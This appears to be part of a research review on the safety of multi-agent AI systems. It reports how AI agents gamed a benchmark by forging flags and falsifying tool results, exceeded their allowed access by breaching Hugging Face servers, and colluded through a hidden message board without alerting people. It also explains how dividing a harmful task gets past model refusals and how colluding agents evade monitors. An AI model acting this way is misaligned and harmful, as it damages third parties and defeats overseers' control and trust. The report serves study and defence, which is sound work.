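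In the revised paper, Kim and colleagues separate two measures. The task-level factor is the ratio of failure rates, which they put at about 1.1 to 1.3. The "trace-level" factors of 17.2 and 4.4 are supposed to measure the extra computation caused by coordination failures between agents, estimated from the tokens in the record of each run. The paper gives no formula for these factors, but other researchers might be able to reconstruct the calculation from the public code, *ybkim95/agent-scaling* (2026).

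This definition is hard to reconcile with the results. The independent agents never communicated, and Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures among them, yet their factor of 17.2 is the highest. These agents also used only 58% more turns than a single agent, so the factor can't describe their total work either.

In a Google Research blog post from January 2026, Kim and colleagues gave another definition, the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. If this rate were the share of mistakes that get through, it could not exceed 1. They presented the two factors in the same post under the heading "Architecture as a safety feature".

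The paper's breakdown of errors by type is better evidence about what a manager catches.

| Type of error | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts itself | 12.3% to 18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Calculation is off by more than 5% | 20.9% to 24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Leaves out facts it already had | 15.8% to 25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
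| Coordination failure | Not applicable | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

The independent agents' error rates all fell within the single agent's range, so they neither corrected nor multiplied these errors. The manager reduced all three ordinary kinds of error, especially omissions, and debate did nearly as well. The hybrid system had a coordination failure rate of 12.4%, which suggests adding messages between workers created new mistakes.

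In the revised regression, the trace-level factor did not significantly predict success once other coordination measures were included (p = 0.658). Kim and colleagues accept that efficiency and overhead explain the differences between systems better than the spread of errors does.

### Choosing an architecture in advance

Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation to predict how well each system would do. In cross-validation, it explains about 37% of the variation in results left out of the fitting (R² = 0.373). A much simpler equation, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little predictive power.

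The equation reportedly predicted the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 54% for a version based only on model capability and 20% for random choice. The equation was fitted to results from other models on the same benchmarks. A lookup table of which architecture usually wins on each benchmark might do as well, but the paper doesn't include that comparison. One of the equation's inputs, efficiency, is also partly calculated from success rates.

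The equation did worse on newer models. Kim and colleagues tested it on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, using the web research tasks. For all three, it predicted that the hybrid system would do best, with 56% success. The hybrid systems scored 39% to 44%, while the best centralised or decentralised system for each model scored 48% to 50%.

Those tests did give some support to the 45% threshold. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and gained only three points from the best group, while the two Gemini models scored 36% and 34% alone and gained 14 points each. Extra agents can therefore still help newer models on tasks where a single agent scores low.

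The 87% figure concerns accuracy on tasks like those in the study. The PlanCraft results show that tasks with ordered steps can suit a single agent. They don't show that pipelines are worse than other groups of agents, because none of the five systems was a fixed chain of agents.

### A single agent with the same thinking budget

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled compute more directly by giving each system the same limit on thinking tokens. These are the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning, excluding the prompt and the final answer. They tested the systems on FRAMES and MuSiQue, two benchmarks with questions that require combining several facts.

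The single agent used the whole budget in one pass. In the sequential system, a planner split the question into steps, workers divided the budget between them, and an aggregator wrote the answer. In the debate, two agents answered the question and criticised each other's answers before an aggregator decided. In the ensemble, several agents answered separately and a judge picked one answer.

At every budget except the lowest, the single agent was the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best, and it used fewer thinking tokens. With 500 tokens, it averaged 39.0% across four models and both benchmarks, against 38.0% for debate, 37.6% for the sequential system and 31.0% for the ensemble. At 100 tokens, debate averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because the models had too few tokens to reason usefully.

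The token budgets for the two Gemini models may not have been equal in practice. Tran and Kiela found that Gemini often produced much less visible reasoning than its budget allowed when called once, and more when a multi-agent system called it several times. On FRAMES with a 500-token budget, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0% alone and 66.0% in both the debate and the sequential system. On the two open models, Qwen3 and a DeepSeek model, the single agent averaged 32.5%, compared with 29.4% for the sequential system and 28.7% for debate.

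They explain the single agent's advantage with a result from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that agents write from it. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary of the chairs invoice can't reveal more about the right payment than the invoice itself. But the inequality compares the best possible use of *C* with the best possible use of *M*, and real models often overlook details in long texts. Tran and Kiela accept that a group may do better when it filters or organises material that a single agent would use badly. The argument also assumes the single agent starts with all the material. In the finance tasks, the agents first had to find it, and several could search at once.

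### Extra agents and reliability

These results are evidence against the general claim that more agents make a system more reliable. Averaged over different kinds of tasks, three of the four multi-agent groups that Kim and colleagues tested succeeded about as often as a single agent but used several times as many turns. The fourth group, made up of independent agents, did clearly worse. In a test with up to nine agents, performance with Gemini 2.0 Flash peaked at seven, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's decentralised system peaked with fewer.

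Voting can still correct errors that agents make independently, and a manager or a peer can catch some mistakes. To show that a multi-agent system is worth using, a developer should compare it with a single agent that has the same compute. For the chairs invoice, the single agent could spend the extra tokens rereading the PDF and rechecking the delivery note.

Neither study included an attacker, so higher accuracy would still leave the system's security untested. Both also weight all failures equally, so refusing to pay a valid invoice would lower the success rate as much as sending €6,200 to a fraudster.

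## Harmful requests given to a single agent, a star, a chain and a mesh

Hagag and colleagues tested what happens when the user is the attacker, whereas accuracy tests use legitimate requests. In the chairs example, the attacker is the dishonest employee who requests payment for furniture nobody ordered, and the company's only protection is an agent that refuses.

With GPT-4o, most groups of agents carried out more harmful requests than a single agent did. A star was the riskiest arrangement for browser tasks and a chain was the riskiest for programming, so the results don't support a single ranking of the arrangements. Several newer models refused most requests in every arrangement.

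### Three environments and 13 configurations

Hagag and colleagues adapted three existing sets of harmful tasks. The browser tasks include phishing, fraud and defamation on mock websites. The coding tasks involve writing functions that would form part of malware, and the desktop tasks include harassment, disinformation and forged identity documents.

The 13 configurations were a single agent, six stars with different workers, a chain, a mesh, and four versions of the star and mesh in which agents saw more of their own or each other's work. In the main comparison, each group had four specialists. For browser tasks, one clicked, one filled in forms, one scrolled and one opened pages. For coding tasks, the specialists were a designer, a programmer, a reviewer and a tester. None of the agents' instructions mentioned safety, so any refusal came from the model's own training.

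The table shows how often GPT-4o completed the harmful task.

| Environment | Harmful tasks | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 100 | 10% | 31% | 16% | 7% |
| Coding | 160 | 9.4% | 17.5% | 42.5% | 20.6% |
| Desktop | 44 | 4.5% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 13.6% |

The star's high rate in the browser and the chain's in coding are unlikely to be due to chance, but most of the smaller gaps could be. Language models scored the runs. Two researchers corrected many errors, then checked 10% of the remaining logs and found that 7% of those scores were wrong. They corrected those too, but the unchecked logs may contain a similar share of errors.

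The desktop percentages represent only 2, 4, 7 and 6 completed tasks, too few for a firm ranking. The order also changes if we count every run with at least one harmful step, whether or not the system finished the task. The single agent and the chain each took harmful steps in 10 of the 44 tasks, the mesh in nine and the star in seven. GPT-4o completed only one of 50 harmless desktop tasks alone and none in a group, so some of its apparent safety there may be inability to do the tasks.

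### Which agent refused

The next table divides GPT-4o's browser and coding runs among the four outcomes that Hagag and colleagues recorded.

| Environment and arrangement | Refused at planning | Refused later | Some harmful steps | Completed harm | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, single agent | 75.0% | 1.0% | 14.0% | 10.0% | 92.9% |
| Browser, star | 45.0% | 2.0% | 22.0% | 31.0% | 97.6% |
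| Browser, chain | 53.0% | 6.0% | 25.0% | 16.0% | 95.2% |
| Browser, mesh | 78.0% | 4.0% | 11.0% | 7.0% | 81.0% |
| Coding, single agent | 84.4% | 2.5% | 3.8% | 9.4% | 58.0% |
| Coding, star | 25.6% | 31.9% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 48.0% |
| Coding, chain | 8.1% | 26.2% | 23.1% | 42.5% | 56.0% |
| Coding, mesh | 33.1% | 26.9% | 19.4% | 20.6% | 54.0% |

Their main explanation is that a group splits the harmful intent across agents, so each specialist sees a harmless piece of the task and no agent assesses the whole. In one browser task, the user asked for an email that impersonated a supplier to obtain confidential project details. The single agent refused. In the star, the manager told one worker what to type in each field and another to press the send button. Both were ordinary actions, and neither worker objected.

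The refusals after delegation fit this explanation. The star's browser workers stopped only 2% of tasks, but its coding workers stopped almost 32%. An instruction to write part of a malicious program probably still reveals its purpose, whereas an instruction to click a button does not.

In the star, each worker saw only part of the task, which explains why workers rarely stopped a harmful browser task once the manager had accepted it. This doesn't explain why the manager accepted it, because the manager read the user's whole request, just as the single agent did. Yet planning refusals fell from 75% with the single agent to 45% with the star in the browser, and from 84% to 26% in coding.

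The coding chain refused only 8% of requests at the planning stage. Hagag and colleagues suggest that the order of designer, programmer, reviewer and tester resembles normal engineering, so a harmful request looks like a legitimate specification by the time it reaches the later agents. The cascades in credit decisions are similar, except that later agents in the coding chain did stop about a quarter of the tasks. The chain completed 4.5 times as much harmful work as the single agent, although the two were about equally good at harmless coding tasks.

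Each agent in the mesh could see the user's goal and so had a chance to refuse, which may explain the mesh's low rate of harm in browser tasks. Low capability is an unlikely explanation. Although the mesh also completed the fewest harmless browser tasks, its agents completed 97.6% of them when they shared a record of their work, and still only 8% of the harmful ones. Seeing the goal was not enough in coding, where the mesh refused only a third of requests at the planning stage.

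### One worker or several specialists

Delegation alone did not make GPT-4o more dangerous in the browser. A manager with one worker completed half as many harmful tasks as a single agent, though the difference was only five tasks. With two specialists, the completion rate rose to 38%.

| GPT-4o arrangement | Browser: refused at planning | Browser: completed harm | Coding: refused at planning | Coding: completed harm |
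|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | 10% | 84.4% | 9.4% |
| Manager and one worker, general plan | 94% | 5% | 53.1% | 14.4% |
| Manager and one worker, detailed plan | 90% | 5% | 47.5% | 23.1% |
| Manager and one worker, one action at a time | 82% | 3% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Manager and two specialists | 40% | 38% | 14.4% | 25.6% |
| Manager and three specialists | 43% | 27% | 13.8% | 23.8% |
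| Manager and four specialists | 45% | 31% | 25.6% | 17.5% |

In the coding tasks, by contrast, harm rose as soon as the manager had a single worker, and it was lower with four specialists than with two. Hagag and colleagues suggest that overlap between specialists helped, because several coding specialists could run Python, while each browser specialist had its own type of action. Delegating to one worker also raised browser harm from 9% to 21% for Qwen3-VL, a weaker model.

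The fourth row doesn't fit the fragmentation explanation well. Its worker received one action at a time, so its instructions were about as narrow as a specialist's, yet the system completed only 3% of the harmful browser tasks. The two-specialist result doesn't fit well either. One of the two workers could both fill in and submit a form, so it might have seen more of a task than any of the four separate specialists, but harm was no lower.

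The manager's tendency to refuse changed more than anything else between the setups with one worker and two specialists. Its instructions also changed, because they now described a team and asked which specialist to use next. Perhaps having to assign work makes the manager less likely to assess whether the work should be done at all. Researchers could test this by having the manager judge the request before they tell it which workers it has.

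In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of what agents see from other differences between the environments. They had expected the effects of architecture to have the same direction in every environment, and still cannot fully explain why the direction varied.

### Giving agents a shared record

If agents did harm mainly because each saw only part of the work, showing them more of it should reduce harm. The table compares groups of four specialists whose memories were private to groups that shared a full record of actions, observations and reasoning.

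| Environment | Star, private → shared | Mesh, private → shared |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | 31.0% → 33.0% | 7.0% → 8.0% |
| Coding | 17.5% → 23.8% | 20.6% → 15.0% |
| Desktop | 9.1% → 9.1% | 13.6% → 18.2% |

Sharing helped in one of the six cases. The paper counts two of the others as worse and three as unchanged, while the LessWrong summary counts four as slightly worse and one as unchanged. They differ only in how they treat the small browser changes. None of the changes is large enough to be convincing on its own; the rise on the desktop, for example, was two tasks.

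In the browser star, workers refused 2% of tasks with or without the shared record, so reading about the other agents' actions evidently did not lead them to object. But a record of past steps may be a poor substitute for the user's original request, especially early in a task, when the record is short.

### Stronger models

The table gives completed browser harm for all six models that Hagag and colleagues tested.

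| Model | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 31% | 16% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 37% | 21% | 20% |
| Llama 70B | 27% | 35% | 26% | 36% |

The arrangement made little difference for the GPT-5 models and Claude, but a large one for Qwen3-VL. For Llama, the mesh was marginally riskier than the star, so the star was not always the worst arrangement. In coding, GPT-5.4 completed no harmful tasks alone, in a star or in a mesh, and two of 160 in a chain.

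The systems rarely completed harmful tasks, but one started them more often than a single agent did. When GPT-5.4 acted as a manager that gave a single worker a detailed plan, planning refusals in the browser fell from 93% to 61%. The system completed 3% of the harmful tasks and took some harmful steps in another 25%. Working alone, GPT-5.4 took harmful steps in 3% of tasks and completed none. A deployed system might do damage without finishing a task, for example by sending the first of several fraudulent messages.

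GPT-5.4 was also less safe on the desktop than elsewhere. As a single agent, it completed five of the 44 harmful tasks, while GPT-4o completed two. The two models took at least one harmful step in a similar number of tasks (nine and ten), but GPT-5.4 finished more of them because it was much better at using the desktop. It completed 42% of the harmless tasks, compared with 2% for GPT-4o.

### Later tests with ORBIT

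The same group ran these experiments on its own general framework, which it released later. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reran the 100 browser tasks with a partly newer set of models. The table shows how often each arrangement completed the harmful tasks.

| Model | Single agent | Star | Star with shared memory | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 3% | 4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 5% | 0% | 3% |
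| Qwen3-235B | 17% | 36% | 34% | 22% |

The star again made a Qwen model much riskier than the single agent, with an increase of 19 points (95% confidence interval 7 to 31). The same model's mesh was not clearly riskier than the single agent. For GPT-5.4 and Claude, the differences are too small to rank the arrangements. As a single agent, GPT-5.4 completed 3% of the tasks here and none in the first study, so gaps of this size can appear even when the model and the arrangement stay the same.

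Hagag and colleagues found that the model mattered more than the arrangement of agents in this environment, though they don't claim that this holds generally. Among single agents, completed harm ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 27% for Llama 70B.

The ORBIT results support the earlier ones but are not an independent replication, because the two papers share several authors and the same browser tasks, and ORBIT's desktop figures come directly from the first paper. ORBIT also tested compromised and colluding agents, and none of its four defences worked against every threat. One defence, a monitor that checked each action, cut a compromised coding agent's success rate from 72% to 12%, but two colluding agents still succeeded 30% of the time.

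### A comparison of existing frameworks

*Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, by a separate team (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025), reports a result more favourable to groups. It compares a single GPT-4o agent with five systems built in existing software frameworks. The table gives the share of harmful tasks each system completed. RedCode tests whether agents will run risky code, SafeArena uses copies of real websites, and AgentHarm tests the misuse of tools.

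| System | RedCode | SafeArena | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 62.5% | 46.0% | 57.3% |
| Magentic, with a manager | 83.7% | 33.6% | 29.0% |
| LangGraph, with a manager | 52.8% | 16.8% | 19.0% |
| OpenAI Agents, with a manager | 69.8% | No result | Inconsistent figures |
| Swarm, peers | 73.0% | 15.9% | 65.9% |
| LangGraph, peers | 24.5% | 17.6% | 27.6% |

The groups completed less harm than the single agent in nine of the 13 comparisons, including all four on SafeArena. On a fourth test, which adds a malicious instruction to an otherwise harmless request, three of the five groups completed more harm than the single agent.

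Multi-agent systems sometimes completed less harm because they failed at harmful tasks rather than because they refused them. On RedCode, the LangGraph manager refused less often than the single agent (12% against 28%) but completed less harm because it failed at more of the tasks it attempted. On SafeArena, the groups were more cautious than the single agent, refusing 30% to 58% of tasks compared with its 20%.

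In both studies, most groups refused fewer harmful coding requests than a single agent did. The studies disagree about web tasks, where the star in the first was much riskier than a single agent and every group in the second was safer than one. The tasks and software differ between the studies, and Arora and colleagues did not hold the agents' roles and tools constant across frameworks, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

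Magentic and LangGraph both had a manager, but Magentic completed twice as many harmful tasks on SafeArena. Arora and colleagues attribute this partly to how finely the manager divides a task. Magentic's manager gives a worker one small action at a time, such as opening a page, while LangGraph's gives it a larger subtask with more context.

Their own breakdown of refusals points mainly to the planning stage.

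| SafeArena outcome | Magentic | LangGraph |
|---|---|---|
| Planner stopped the task | 3.1% | 52.4% |
| Worker stopped the task | 30.5% | 15.6% |
| No agent refused | 66.4% | 30.4% |

Workers stopped about 31% of the tasks that the planner did not stop in Magentic and 33% in LangGraph, so the extra context made little visible difference to how often workers refused. However, LangGraph's planner had already removed many tasks, perhaps the most obviously harmful ones, so its workers may have faced harder cases. The largest difference was again in how often the agent that read the whole request refused it.

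The software also determines whether a refusal stops the task. Magentic had no clear rule for stopping when its planner declined to produce a plan, so it sometimes passed the task to the workers anyway. Some of the planner's refusals may therefore appear in the table as workers' refusals. In up to about 5% of RedCode tasks, a worker refused and the manager gave the job to a different worker. Ending the job after any refusal would prevent this, but it would also stop legitimate jobs when a worker refuses by mistake.

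When Arora and colleagues ran Magentic on a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, the planner stopped no AgentHarm tasks, but the workers stopped 82%. On RedCode, the workers stopped fewer than 1%. Workers can recognise some harmful requests even when they see only part of the task, but probably only when the individual instructions look harmful.

### Divided tasks in an espionage campaign

Attackers have also divided harmful work in practice. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude in a cyber-espionage campaign. According to Anthropic, the attackers' system split the operation into technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own, and Claude carried them out without the full malicious context.

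This is evidence that fragmentation can help an attacker, but it does not show how much. The attackers also claimed to be doing defensive security testing, and that false explanation may have mattered as much as dividing the work. There is also no comparison with the same requests given in full to one agent. Fragmentation may well be more effective when the attacker divides the task before any model sees it, because no manager can then refuse the original request.

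### What the tests leave out

None of these experiments included a judged debate or a vote. The mesh that Hagag and colleagues tested is the nearest equivalent to peer voting. ORBIT includes a customer-service environment in which a committee of peers acts by consensus, but the published experiments omit it.

Hagag and colleagues cite evidence that debate can amplify harmful requests, but they give no rate to compare with those for the star, chain and mesh.

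## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026: separate agents that formed a network

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided which agents could exchange messages. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents that it intended to keep apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

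*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. The three investigators worked for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI set the period they could examine, agreed seven questions with them and could remove non-public information from their report, but did not pay them for the work. OpenAI published its own incident report on 26 August, the same day as theirs.

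### The intended and the actual structure

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit a known flaw in a program. To prove that it has succeeded, an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Each agent had its own task and its own isolated computing environment. The intended system therefore had even fewer connections than the independent arrangement that Kim and colleagues tested, in which an aggregator collected the agents' answers.

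The agents shared one service, an internal store from which they installed software. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help there. Other agents found the request and replied. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

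| | What OpenAI intended | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | None between agents | About 1,200 agents read and wrote on one board |
| Memory | Each agent had only its own | The board kept findings after their authors had stopped |
| Division of work | One task per agent | Agents joined shared projects, some of them with coordinators |
| Instructions | From the evaluation | Also from other agents |

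The attack grew out of these shared projects. On 10 July, an agent posted working Hugging Face credentials to the board, and early the next morning it found a way to obtain private data from the company's servers. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours quickly joined in. By that afternoon, about 60% of the board's messages and files concerned the attack. Many agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

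OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed it on 21 July. By its account, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to Sol. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for both models to measure their full abilities.

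### Sharing findings and dividing work

The agents used the board mainly to exchange information. Excluding files and unclassified entries, 53% of the messages shared information or ideas, 27% were questions or requests, 10% reported results, and only 5% were mainly about coordination.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. Many thought this cheat would fail, because the paper describing ExploitGym had led them to expect a scorer that would read their transcripts and reject improperly obtained flags. OpenAI had not set up that check, so the cheat would have worked. The founding agent passed on the mistaken belief in its notes, and it spread through the board as efficiently as a correct discovery. Hundreds of agents then spent days looking for ways around a check that did not exist.

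A hierarchy also emerged, although nobody had designed one. The founding agent handed its work to another agent that had the same task and a larger budget. While this successor was active, it sent about 10% of the assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the successor. Other agents later coordinated most of the attack on Hugging Face.

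The agents also developed rules for shared work. An agent could own a file, ask others to hold off changing it, or veto a proposal. In one case, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate announced a countdown to give others time to veto, then restored the file. The owner thanked it on returning. Another agent proposed a riskier step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived. Some agents ignored requests to hold off.

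Any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action it had not intended. At least 19 agents then began to sign messages cryptographically, but they signed only 429, and one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A valid signature proved that a message came from the holder of a particular key, but it gave the sender no authority to assign work or approve an attack.

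### Taking up and refusing proposals

Agents often accepted proposals that could harm their own chances of success. Some of the group's experiments were likely to make the agent that ran them fail its task, so coordinators appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left. One agent promised to run such an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another urged it to keep its promise, arguing that it had already spoiled its own score and that the result would help hundreds of others. The first agent appears to have agreed.

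Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One that carried on gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it". This looks like conformity, but the transcripts can't show what the same agent would have done without its peers.

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using the access it had obtained. A third asked on the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. An agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the third agent dropped the idea. The agent that vetoed it appears to be the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials.

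The veto worked because the proposer had asked for consent and accepted the answer. The agent that refused to join the attack could not block it, because the other agents did not need its agreement. Arora and colleagues found a similar weakness in a designed system, where the manager sometimes responded to a worker's refusal by giving the job to another worker.

None of the agents tried to alert a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that briefly considered doing so. They dropped the idea because they thought reporting was not their task or saw no easy way to do it. Some instead raised their concerns on the message board, with the group that was causing the problem.

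### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand the scorer rather than to steal answers. Their main evidence is the stated reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour on 11 July. Most agents gave several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
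| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all the agents mentioned both of the first two reasons, so the conclusion depends on which was the main one. In the analysis, the main reason was the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The investigators add that these two motives were often hard to separate, because an agent might want the records to learn how the scorer worked.

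Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that the models were looking for answers that would let them pass the benchmark, and OpenAI's incident report also describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. These earlier accounts are incomplete but have some basis, since 89 of the 100 agents expressed some interest in solutions or records.

The investigators have limited confidence in their findings. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, classified the reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check its work in detail. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. At least 96 of the transcripts also contained tool results that agents had deliberately falsified. The falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out others that were better hidden.

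### The topology that agents can use

OpenAI's plan included no links between agents. To message each other directly, 1,200 agents would have needed about 719,000 links, one for every pair. With a shared board, each agent needed only a connection to the board. Removing direct links therefore does not separate agents that can all read and write in the same place.

A more useful map of a system would include a link from one agent to another whenever the first can write something the second can read. That covers shared folders, databases, software stores and outside websites as well as messages. Suppose four agents check the chairs invoice separately before voting but save their notes in the same folder. A diagram of messages would show four independent voters, but one might read another's verdict and copy it. An instruction planted in the invoice could also spread through the notes to an agent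 that had missed it.

When an agent's environment reset, the agent lost part of its memory, but its messages stayed on the shared board. This let new agents take over an attack without repeating the earlier work. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, a shared pool of messages also helped programming agents recover missing information.

Events before the attack show how persistent such links can be. Agents in training runs had been leaving notes for each other in the software store since May. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an evaluation whose agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call team advised that it did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. After an outage, OpenAI rebuilt the store on 6 July, which erased the old messages.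 By 8 July, agents had started a new board using a different method.

Only a small share of the tens of thousands of agents joined the board, so access alone did not produce the network. Those that joined were mostly stuck on tasks that may have been impossible. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. Whether agents use the links available to them therefore depends partly on their goals and persistence.

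### What one incident can establish

The incident is strong evidence that a system's actual topology can differ from the intended one. It is much weaker evidence about which topology is safest, because OpenAI did not run the same models on the same tasks with communication fully blocked or with a manager included by design.

A manager that saw the proposal to attack Hugging Face might have refused it. But the coordinators that emerged on the board assigned agents to parts of the attack, and Triedman and colleagues showed that a designed manager can also pass on harmful instructions. Adding a manager would not have removed the hidden links either, because workers could have used the software store to communicate without the manager's knowledge.

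The incident does not show that communication between agents caused all the misconduct. In May, an agent in a training run searched Hugging Face for a missing file using an access token that a user of the site had exposed. OpenAI does not mention other agents helping it. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, but say confirming this would take further experiments. They also could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By 13 July, the group had still not found a general way to fool the scorer it imagined.

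The models' training may have mattered as much as the shared store. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and believes they extended this habit to improvised channels. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents communicated without authorisation at a roughly constant rate, but serious cases, such as sharing data they were not meant to exchange, rose sharply. Training sometimes rewarded this behaviour. Models with different training might have ignored the board or reported it.

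### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI describes communication between agents as "not inherently problematic" and still lets its models communicate through the official tool. The changes are meant to remove unofficial channels, detect them sooner and make agents less willing to follow messages that arrive through them.

The company is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that its higher-risk agents can reach. This addresses the hidden links most directly, because agents can't pass messages through a store that only one of them can use.

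OpenAI has also extended its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to training and evaluation runs for its most advanced models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity appears. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they should pause the activity. A new response plan will make unauthorised coordination between agents, or between separate runs, a reason to escalate. Under such a rule, staff would have had to respond to the message board they noticed on 27 June even before the agents had done any visible damage.

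OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about the board in their reasoning, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. The monitoring would also be less useful if it raised many false alarms. Agents that coordinate less openly would be harder to catch, and in the ORBIT tests, colluding agents got past a monitor more often than a lone agent did.

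OpenAI is expanding its training and testing of interacting agents so that they resist manipulation through unverified channels. It also reports that the instructions and software around its public products can cut the models' tendency to compromise outside systems by a factor of more than 100. Those experiments are preliminary and measure how a model behaves on ExploitGym tasks. A test closer to the July incident would give many agents impossible tasks and a shared place to write, then count how many join a harmful project and how many report it.
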